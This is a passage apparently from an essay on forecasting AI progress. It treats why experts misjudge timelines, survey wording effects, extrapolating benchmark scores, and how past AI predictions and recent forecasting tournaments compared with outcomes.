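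Yudkowsky drew a different moral, which has held up less well. He thought that the researchers in the parable needed to understand addition and that clever ways around their ignorance would fail. The proposals he mocked included using much more computing power, getting the knowledge from the Web, and training neural networks "without knowing how they do them". Developers have since built LLMs in roughly this way, and the models can add and do much else. In 2007 Yudkowsky could not see how such methods would work and inferred that they wouldn't, which is close to the mistake he warned about in 2017.

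### Rutherford and Szilard

Clarke and Yudkowsky both use the physicist Ernest Rutherford as an example. Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke about splitting it at the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester on 11 September 1933. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, reprints the report in the next day's *Times*. According to the report, Rutherford called splitting the nucleus "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and said anyone who looked for a source of power in it "was talking moonshine".

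Rutherford was discussing beams of protons. Protons and nuclei are both positively charged, so they repel each other, and most of the protons miss. Suppose each hit releases thirty times the energy of the proton, but only one proton in a hundred million hits. The beam would then use more than three million times the energy it releases. No power station has ever worked this way, and no one who made that calculation would expect one to.

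Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany that spring, read the report in London on 12 September. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, following the historian Richard Rhodes, dates his answer to the same day. The neutron, discovered the year before, has no charge, so nuclei do not repel it. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could split two more nuclei, which would release four neutrons, and so on. After about 81 doublings, there would be as many neutrons as atoms in a kilogram of uranium-235. The process would need no beam once started.

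Szilard applied for a patent on the idea of a chain reaction on 12 March 1934, but he still did not know which element to use. Wellerstein points out in *Atomic Patents* that Szilard did not yet know about nuclear fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus into two large parts. He first favoured beryllium, which can't sustain a chain reaction, and then tried and failed to raise £2,000 to have every element tested. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence for fission in uranium in December 1938. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, reports that in 1939 Enrico Fermi, one of the world's leading nuclear physicists, responded to the idea of a chain reaction with "Nuts!" When a colleague asked what he meant, he said that it was a "remote possibility" and put it at 10 percent. Fermi's team started the first chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

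| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 September 1933 | Rutherford's talk in Leicester |
| 12 September 1933 | Szilard thinks of a chain reaction |
| 12 March 1934 | Szilard applies for a patent |
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann find evidence of fission |
| 1939 | Fermi gives a chain reaction a 10% chance |
| 2 December 1942 | First chain reaction |

Rutherford was right if he was speaking only of the methods of 1933, but accounts differ on whether he was. The report in *Nature*, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), gives his warning without limiting it to protons, though it also predicts that the neutron will be "a very powerful weapon of research". In New Zealand, the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported that experiments had proved all hope of releasing the atom's energy to be moonshine. In another version he adds "with the means at present at our disposal", while in a 1939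 biography he says that we are "not likely ever" to control atomic energy commercially.

Rutherford may also have been insincere. Backreaction cites the historian John Jenkin, who argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might work and played down the prospect because he feared a terrible new weapon. If so, his remark is not evidence of how hard he thought the problem was.

Szilard's experience is better evidence for Yudkowsky's second step. He had the central idea, yet even he couldn't see what remained to be done, and his best guess about the next step was wrong. Fermi's case shows that a leading expert can think success unlikely less than four years before achieving it himself. But his 10% estimate was not necessarily a bad forecast, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

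### How much evidence felt difficulty provides

Experts may fail to see a route both when success is near and when it is far off, but they are probably not equally likely to fail in both cases. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much this difference matters.

Suppose that success is either less than 5 years away or more than 20, and that at first the two seem equally likely. Suppose also that experts would see no route 95% of the time if success is more than 20 years off, and 70% of the time if it is less than 5. (These figures are invented.) Now imagine 200 possible worlds, 100 of each kind. Experts see no route in 95 of the worlds where success is distant and in 70 of those where it is near, which makes 165 in all. The chance that success is distant is therefore

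95 / (95 + 70) ≈ 58%

So the experts' failure to see a route is only weak evidence for a long wait, moving even odds to 58:42. To go from even odds to 90% confidence in a long wait, one would have to believe that experts fail to see a route less than 11% of the time when success is under five years away. The history of flight and nuclear power suggests a much higher figure, though someone who thinks that building AGI is like building a bridge, where engineers can see every stage in advance, might accept the lower one.

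Asking more experts helps less than one might expect, because AI researchers read the same papers and use the same tools. When one misses a step, the others probably miss it too. When ten experts see no route, the odds rise to (95/70)¹⁰, or about 21 to 1, only if they judged independently.

A comment on Yudkowsky's essay describes someone rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the successful one, the expected number of rolls remaining is 20. A person who says "about twenty more" just before the 1 comes up has therefore estimated correctly, but it would be a mistake to say "certainly not in the next five", because the chance of a 1 in five rolls is about 23%.

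None of this affects other reasons for expecting a long wait. Someone who already sees an 80% chance that success is more than 20 years away, because of costs or base rates, should raise that to 84% on learning that experts see no route. They may be right about AGI, but most of their confidence comes from those other reasons.

### Famous mistakes and forgotten successes

Clarke's examples are a biased sample, because writers remember the experts who dismissed aircraft and forget those who dismissed the thousands of inventions that never worked. Experts who reject perpetual motion machines have been right every time. The famous cases show that experts sometimes see no route shortly before success, but not how often success soon follows when experts see no route. We would need to know that to accept Clarke's "First Law", which says that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something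 impossible "is very probably wrong". Yudkowsky avoids this error, since he says that people also predicted a wait of decades when the wait really was decades.

Fusion power is a better counterexample to Yudkowsky than perpetual motion, which physicists reject because it violates well-tested laws, not because they can't think of a design. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted at a United Nations conference that people would find a way to control fusion energy within two decades, but nobody had a working fusion power station in 1975. It took until December 2022 for a laboratory to get more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel target, and the lasers had drawn far more than that from the grid. Physicists had understood the basic reaction since the 1930s, but confining the hot fuel proved much harder than they had expected. In 1955, people who thought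 the problem was very hard made better forecasts than those who thought they could see how to solve it.

AI has similar cases. Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, but it took thirty years longer. Clarke himself told an audience at the California Institute of Technology in about 1970 that ultra-intelligent machines would "probably happen by the year 2001".

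The Bayes example can be adjusted to include such errors. In the original figures, experts think they see a route only 5% of the time when success is more than 20 years off. Optimism is then strong evidence, because when experts think they see a route, the chance that success is near is 30/35, or 86%. But if experts see a false route 25% of the time, their optimism raises the chance that success is near from 50% to only 55%, and their pessimism raises the chance that it is distant to only 52%. In a field where people often see routes that aren't there, neither optimism nor pessimism helps much in predicting when success will come.

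### When experts' intuitions are reliable

Experts' intuitions are sometimes very good. A chess master can often find a strong move at a glance, and an experienced nurse may notice that a baby is ill before any test shows it. Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein studied the skill of firefighters and others who decide under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting such judgements. The situation must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. They also agreed that a person's confidence is a poor sign that the conditions hold, and that someone can have skill at one part of a job and none at another.

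Forecasts about AI vary widely in how well they meet these conditions:

| Forecast | Are conditions regular? | When does feedback come? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a current model can do a given programming job | Mostly | Within minutes or hours |
| How well a larger model will predict text | Yes, while the training method stays the same | After each training run |
| A benchmark score two years from now | Only until someone finds a better method | After two years |
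| When AGI will arrive | Nobody knows | Only once it has arrived |

Developers can make accurate predictions about larger models. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes how its engineers predicted the finished model's average error in predicting text from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. People who forecast benchmark scores see the results often enough to learn from them. (A later section compares such forecasts with the results.) Nobody has had any practice at predicting the arrival of AGI, because it has not happened yet. A researcher with twenty years of experience may know better than anyone what today's models get wrong, but have had no chance to learn how long such faults take to fix.

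The conditions also help explain Clarke's examples. Several of the people he quotes were astronomers commenting on aircraft and rockets. The best known is Simon Newcomb, who announced at about the time of the Wright brothers' first flight that he had shown practical long-distance flight to be impossible with any known materials, machinery or forces. Newcomb had decades of feedback on his predictions of planetary positions but none on predictions about aircraft. Rutherford had spent years firing particles at nuclei and counting the hits, so his judgement that proton beams waste energy met both conditions. Neither condition would have held for a forecast that nobody would ever find another way to release the energy.

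## How people come to judge a task too hard for machines

People who have had no practice at forecasting AGI still give answers. Turing thought that they generalised from the machines they had seen. They may also base their answers on how hard a task is for a person, or on any numbers in the question. These habits can make AGI look nearer or further away. Researchers have tested some of them in experiments, but the evidence for others is mostly anecdotal.

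### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. People now call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that seeing and moving have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both well without noticing the work involved. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels hard because people are still not very good at it. The effort a task takes a person is therefore a poor guide to the computing it needs. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes most people several minutes, and a cheap chip does it in less than a thousandth of a second.

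The psychologist Steven Pinker went too far when he later wrote that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". Alphabetizing a list of names is easy for both people and computers, and predicting next year's share prices is hard for both. People rarely cite such cases because they are unsurprising. A collection of striking mismatches therefore can't show that tasks that are hard for people are generally easy for machines, or the reverse. That would require a fair sample of all tasks, and there is no agreed way to draw one.

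The evolutionary explanation also fits recent history badly. Vision is far older than language, so it should have been harder to automate, but neural networks could classify photographs about ten years before any program could hold a good conversation. The supply of data may be a better explanation. The web contains a vast amount of text and pictures, but no comparable record of the forces in a person's fingers as they fold a shirt. If that is why household robots have lagged behind chatbots, they could improve quickly once companies collect such records, regardless of how long hands took to evolve.

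### Predicting an AI's results from human difficulty

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), two researchers at Harvard, tested whether people judge how hard a task is for a machine by how hard it is for humans. (This Dreyfuss is not the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus.) They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured the difficulty of each by the share of adults who got it wrong. They then gave the problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which got 82% right, against 67% for the average person. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, so knowing how hard people found a problem was almost no help in predicting whether ChatGPT would solve it.

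In one study, researchers paid 911 people to estimate, as accurately as they could, the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems. Another 222 people made the same estimates for a randomly chosen person.

| | Easiest problems | Hardest problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates for a person | 85% | 30% | 64% |
| Estimates for ChatGPT | 90% | 65% | 80% |
| ChatGPT's actual results | About 80% | About 80% | 82% |

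The average estimate for ChatGPT was nearly right, but people expected too much of it on easy problems and too little on hard ones. For each additional 10% of adults who failed a problem, the estimates fell by about 3 points for ChatGPT and by nearly 7 for a random person. Among those who thought most highly of the random person's ability, the estimates for that person fell at almost the same rate as the estimates for ChatGPT. So people may have pictured ChatGPT as someone very good at mathematics, without being even partly aware that different problems are hard for it.

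Participants also saw whether ChatGPT had solved one other problem, and could then revise an estimate. A success on a hard problem raised their estimates about 13 points more than a success on an easy one, if one applies the measured rate to the problems used. A failure on an easy problem lowered them about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. This reasoning makes sense for a schoolchild, because a pupil who can't add is unlikely to manage algebra. But for this version of ChatGPT, results on easy and hard problems were equally informative.

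Practice did not remove the error. In another experiment, 117 people chose between a human and an AI 60 times, and learned after each choice whether their pick had succeeded. People solved 78% of one set of problems and 23% of the other, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the AI only the problems that people found hard. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem, compared with 15% when the same AI was presented as a plain "black box". In this experiment, thinking of the AI as a kind of person led people to trust it too much.

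In a field experiment with a chatbot that gives advice to parents, people trusted the chatbot too little when they judged it by how strange its mistakes seemed. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real answers that other parents had rated as equally useless. Some contained mistakes a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat to someone who had asked which brand to buy. Others were stranger, such as recommending baby food in reply to the same question. Afterwards, 49% of those who saw the understandable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the strange ones. Only 3.3% and 1.3%, respectively, went on to use the chatbot.

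Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, covered a much wider range of subjects. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer one question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and then gave a new estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles. Most random pairs of questions produced no change, because people saw no connection between subjects such as television comedy and arithmetic. Mistakes had more influence than successes. A statistical model of the judgements predicted a change of mind 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

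Vafa and colleagues also used that model to compare what people would expect of eight language models with how those models performed. When a user needs to be only 50% sure before relying on an answer, people's expectations fit GPT-4 best. When the user needs to be 99% sure, they fit GPT-4 worst, because people who had seen it answer one question well became too confident about others. The difference at 99% was small, with scores from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for the highest-scoring model, so it is weak evidence that people misjudge more capable models more. In one case, a model worked out a quantity in economics and then failed at basic arithmetic, a combination that hardly anyone would expect in a person.

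*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly reports that participants expected an AI's different abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

These experiments show that people misjudge what an existing system can do. They don't measure how anyone forecasts AGI, and their participants were members of the public, not AI researchers. Researchers may judge difficulty in several ways. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the tasks that respondents expected AI to take longest to master included wiring a house, as Moravec's paradox would suggest, and proving publishable theorems, as we would expect if respondents assumed that tasks hard for people are hard for machines.

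### How the wording of a question changes the date

That survey provides the best evidence that experts' dates depend on how the question is asked. Its forecasts for every occupation were decades later than those for every task. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in both their earlier surveys.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
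| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Chance can't easily explain a gap of this size three times in a row. The gap is also far larger than the effect of new evidence. ChatGPT appeared between the last two surveys, yet the forecast date for machines doing every task moved by only 13 years.

The other wording effect from the first section involves the same event in both versions: the 50% point for every task was 17 years away for respondents who gave years, and 34 for those who gave probabilities. The raw answers, before any curve-fitting, differ in the same direction. According to Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, the median respondents answered as follows:

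| Asked "How many years until the chance is...?" | Asked "What is the chance within...?" |
|---|---|
| 10%: 5 years | 10 years: 10% |
| 50%: 20 years | 20 years: 30% |
| 90%: 50 years | 40 years: 50% |

Respondents with a settled view about AI should give consistent forecasts whether they are asked how likely a milestone is within a given number of years or how many years it will take to become that likely. Grace and colleagues assigned the two wordings at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views on average. The mismatch therefore suggests that many respondents had no settled view and formed an answer on the spot, starting from the numbers in the question. Someone who reads "10 years" may think that is soon and give a low probability, and someone who reads "10%" may think that is a low probability and give a short period. The medians are all round numbers, which fits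 this explanation, though people also round off views they have held for years.

The gap between tasks and occupations is harder to interpret, because the two questions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, respondents had to name a job they thought would be among the last for machines to take over. Thinking of such a job first could easily have made full automation seem further off. If it did, a sense of difficulty changed the dates respondents predicted, but nobody has run the survey without that step to find out.

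Which answer people publicise also matters. Adamczewski found that people had reported the date for tasks far more widely than the date for occupations. When he pooled the two questions and took medians, the 50% point was 2073, although he had very low confidence that medians were the better method. He prefers to report a range, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Even that range hides much of the disagreement, since a quarter of the experts put the chance by 2048 below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%.

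The surveys were still done with care. Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, wrote to about 20,000 researchers in 2023, and 15% took part. It had tried out the questions on people who thought aloud as they answered. It also keeps asking in several ways because earlier surveys showed that the wording affected the answers. A survey with a single wording would have produced one date and hidden this effect. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, Grace advises readers to treat the forecasts as "rough estimates". The next survey, from December 2024, came out in 2026, and Todd reports that its median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054.

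### Reading growth as a straight line

People who follow benchmark scores can easily make a different mistake by assuming that scores will keep rising by the same number of points each generation. If the best system scores 2% on a new test and its successor scores 4%, they would expect 50% to be another 23 generations away.

But scores often rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they near 100%. A simple way to describe such a curve uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If p is the score, the log-odds are

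ln(p / (1 − p))

Progress is steady on this scale if every generation multiplies the odds by the same factor. Going from 2% to 4% changes the odds from 2/98 to 4/96, which multiplies them by about 2.04. If each generation does this again, the scores are:

| Generations after the 2% score | Adding two points | Multiplying the odds by 2.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 6% | 8% |
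| 3 | 8% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 26% |
| 5 | 12% | 42% |
| 6 | 14% | 60% |

The score passes 50% after about five and a half generations instead of 24. Todd says a version of this mistake was one reason his forecasts in early 2025 were too slow. He had not fully appreciated that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. Plain doubling and the odds rule give almost the same results at low scores, but plain doubling would soon take the score past 100%, which is impossible.

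The same mistake can make progress seem to have stopped near the top of a test. A rise from 96% to 98% also multiplies the odds by 2.04, although it adds only two points. It halves the number of errors, which matters a great deal to someone using the system to check prescriptions.

Scores don't have to follow this curve, and two scores aren't enough to tell whether they do. On ARC-AGI-3, the games without instructions described earlier, the best score rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July and 62.7% in September. The odds grew about sixteenfold in the first four months and about twentyfold in the next two, so even a forecaster who used log-odds would have predicted too low a score for September. Scores on other tests have stalled for years. Low scores are also noisy. If a system can do 3% of tasks of some kind, then on a random sample of 100 it has about a 42% chance of completing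 2 or fewer and about a 35% chance of completing 4 or more, so the rise from 2% to 4% might be luck.

Psychologists have good evidence that people underestimate growth of this kind. In experiments published by Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria in 1975, people looked at a rapidly growing series of numbers and guessed how it would continue. Often two-thirds of them guessed less than a tenth of the correct value. It is less clear whether AI researchers make the same mistake about their own field. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their area had come towards human-level performance since they began working in it. At that rate, the median area would get there in 19 years. Asked directly, the same respondents forecast a 50% chance of machines being better than humans at every task within 24 years. So for most of them, extrapolating at a constant rate would not have given a later date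 than their direct forecasts did, even though 60% thought progress had been faster in the second half of their careers and only 17% thought it had been slower.

### The AI effect

When a machine succeeds at something that seemed to require intelligence, people often decide that the task didn't require it after all. Researchers call this the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed up the attitude around 1970 as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet."

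Dismissing an ability as "mere computation" once a machine has it can distort a person's sense of progress. Suppose someone lists ten abilities that a truly intelligent machine would need, and machines acquire seven of them over twenty years. If she keeps the original list, she sees that machines have seven of the ten. If she crosses off each ability once a machine has it, three are left and machines have none of them. She will feel that the field has got nowhere, as she would have at any point in those twenty years.

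People sometimes have good reason to change their minds about what a task requires. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and would do other things besides play chess. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat Kasparov in 1997. The right conclusion was that chess needs less general intelligence than Hofstadter had thought, and a critic who still called chess the test of a mind would have been wrong. It is fair to ask critics to name the next test before a machine passes it, and to say how passing it would change their forecast.

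Optimists can also redefine intelligence, by loosening the definition until an existing system meets it. A fixed definition such as LEAP's protects against both habits, because the panel has to judge a system by criteria it wrote down beforehand.

Most of the evidence for the AI effect is anecdotes and quotations, and the people who collect them have little reason to record critics who admitted they were wrong. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin found something similar to the effect in experiments published in 2023. People who had just read about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes, such as having a personality, as more essential to being human than did people who had read about something else. This finding is about what people think makes us human, not what they count as intelligence or when they expect AGI, so the link to forecasts is still a guess.

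### Incentives

People's public predictions also depend on the penalty for being wrong. Suppose that a professor would lose ten points of reputation for wrongly predicting AGI within ten years, but only two for wrongly predicting that it won't arrive by then, since most of her colleagues would have made the same mistake. If she thinks the chance of AGI within ten years is p, her expected loss is 10(1 − p) for the bold prediction and 2p for the cautious one. The bold prediction is safer only if p is above 10/12, or 83%. Suppose that the penalties are reversed for the founder of an AI company, who will struggle to raise money after telling investors that the product is decades away. The founder does better to predict AGI within ten years as soon as p is above 17%. If both privately think that the chance is 50%, the founder will publicly predict AGI within ten years and the professor will predict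 that it won't arrive by then.

The numbers are invented, but people in the field do describe both pressures. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a remark in *The Economist* that some of the grandest claims about AI may be made "with at least one eye on marketing". In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei (2024), the head of Anthropic, explained that he had said little about the benefits of powerful AI partly because companies that talk about them can sound like propagandists. He also complained that people who discuss radical futures often adopt a "sci-fi" tone, which leads others to take their claims less seriously. A researcher who wants to be taken seriously may therefore keep quiet about a forecast that AGI is near, whatever the evidence for it.

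It is hard to say how large these effects are. Company leaders may give early dates for AGI because they profit from doing so, but they may also have joined those companies because they already expected AGI soon, and they see unreleased systems that professors don't. Comparing the two groups' forecasts can't show how much each of these factors matters. A forecast can also be right even if the person making it has a motive.

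Anonymous surveys should reduce the pressure to please investors or colleagues, but they give people little reason to think hard. AI Impacts paid its respondents about $50 each for taking part. Dreyfuss and Raux could pay people according to the accuracy of their estimates because they already knew which problems ChatGPT had solved, but nobody can yet do that for a forecast about 2047.

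## How forecasts of AI progress have compared with what happened

It is too early to judge a forecast for 2047, but many forecasts were for dates that have already passed. The best-known ones from the 1950s and 1960s predicted thinking machines far too soon. Since 2022, most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI's scores on tests would rise, although several famous forecasts about AI in particular jobs were again too early.

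### Simon, Minsky and Good

Herbert Simon, who expected a computer chess champion within ten years, also wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". He was wrong whether he wrote this in 1965, the date people usually give, or in 1960, the date given by Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many early predictions to read them in context.

Simon's technical claim was that machines would be able to do every job. Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate this prediction, because Simon added that humans would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment. But that addition is about economics, since people could keep jobs that machines were able to do, just as a lawyer who types faster than her secretary may still leave the typing to him.

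Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, said in 1961, aged 33, that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He died in 2016. In 1967 he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he probably didn't say this. He denied it, and the article, by Brad Darrach, contained other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

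The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than his first date.

These men were bolder than many of their colleagues. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. The last group was right, since nobody had built such a system by 2022. Muehlhauser suggests that early sceptics may have had less reason to publish their views.

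### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong assigned each of the 95 a single year, using the midpoint if the person had given a range. About a third of the dates were 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made (21 of the 62 that the paper attributes to experts and 13 of the 33 it attributes to non-experts). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and they showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts and that recent predictions probably had the same faults as the failed ones.

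They also disproved a popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just before they die. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the person's expected lifespan.

The finding about experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether someone was an expert. It did have a column for how each person had arrived at a date, and one possible entry was "expert authority", which seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and laypeople who relied on experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read the 62 entries with this label as 62 experts. Darrach therefore counted as an expert and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter as a non-expert, while Hans Moravec and Good, who had each made several predictions, counted as both. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was an error.

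Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. The difference is weak evidence about which group is more accurate, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out a separate flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. A prediction can't fail until its date has passed. Suppose that every year from 1980 to 2009 one person predicted AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By the start of 2010, 20 of the ten-year predictions would have failed, along with 10 of the twenty-year ones and none of the thirty-year ones. Most of the failures would therefore be short-range predictions, whatever the merits of the rest. Until AGI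 arrives, forecasts of its date can be proved too early but not too late, so their record is bound to look overoptimistic.

One of Armstrong and Sotala's findings still holds after both corrections. Predictions were often fifty years apart, and two predictions that far apart can't both be close to the correct date.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Forecasts of nearer events can be wrong in either direction. In 2022 the organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put 172 questions about AI, climate, weapons and disease to 169 people. Some were experts in one of these fields, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly of political and economic events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 questions to come due.

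Four of them concerned AI's results on tests. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
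| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters especially, but overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with respective forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million.

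The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made the experts more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Their better results on AI may therefore reflect general optimism about their own fields rather than special insight into language models.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a great deal, but even the medians did not clearly beat the trend rule.

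The superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked readers to forecast where several measures would stand at the end of the year. Half of the 421 people who answered expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were not typical of researchers. Epoch AI compared the group's median answers with the results.

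| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is expert level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
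| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for test scores were good on the whole, and the one for the mathematics test FrontierMath was nearly exact. The forecast for Cybench was the furthest off. Epoch AI suspects two causes, based on the few dozen respondents who explained their answers. Some relied on how hard the test seemed instead of extending the trend in scores. Others thought companies would hide high scores to avoid scrutiny.

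The respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the best score to about 72% by the time many of them answered, and some reasoned that scores usually rise fast from there until a test is nearly solved. All the models that Epoch AI had tested had together solved 87% of the problems, so a score of 88% would have required one model to solve more than all of them combined.

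The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey used an old starting figure, OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The combined total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But a forecast that tripled that total, at the high end of the growth rates people mentioned, would still have been too low at $19.2 billion, since revenue grew 4.8-fold.

### LEAP

The AI Digest's readers decided for themselves whether to take part. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey designed to avoid this self-selection. LEAP, whose definition of AGI appeared in the first section, began in June 2025 with 339 invited experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The panel answers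 every month, so researchers can see whether people change their minds as evidence comes in.

For many questions, panelists give a median and the values they think the result has a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below. If a panelist judges their own uncertainty well, about half of all results should fall between those two outer values. So a forecast can be reasonable even when its median is wrong, and results across many questions will show if a panelist's ranges are consistently too narrow.

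In April 2026 LEAP asked its panellists what time horizon, at 80% success, AI would reach on software tasks by the end of the year. The best figure then was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of just over 3 hours for Anthropic's Mythos preview. The table compares this result with the panel's median forecasts, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute, and with two other forecasts.

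| Source | Time horizon by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| LEAP, public | 3 hours |
| LEAP, experts | 3.4 hours |
| LEAP, superforecasters | 3.5 hours |
| METR's trend, continued | 3 hours |
| Todd | 6 hours |
| *Best result by 8 May 2026* | *3.1 hours* |

The fourth row comes from Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025. The trend did no better than the panel here, because progress had become faster than the trend.

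The panel also underestimated the use of AI at work, but for a different reason. According to Todd, most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%. They had been told that the share in November 2024 was 2%. The economists who produced that figure later revised it to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Measured from the midpoint, the share grew by about 40%, whereas the panel had expected it to double. So the panel may have overestimated the growth and still forecast too low a share because the figure it started from was too low.

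### AI 2027 and Todd's comparison

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes with dates and numbers how AI might become superintelligent within a few years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and estimated that progress on the measurable ones was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a development the scenario placed ten months after publication would take a little over fifteen months.

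The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, not in June as predicted. Its revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. The accuracy of the time-horizon forecast depends on which curve one compares progress with. Progress kept up with a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but was only two-thirds as fast as the team's published curve, which contained an error.

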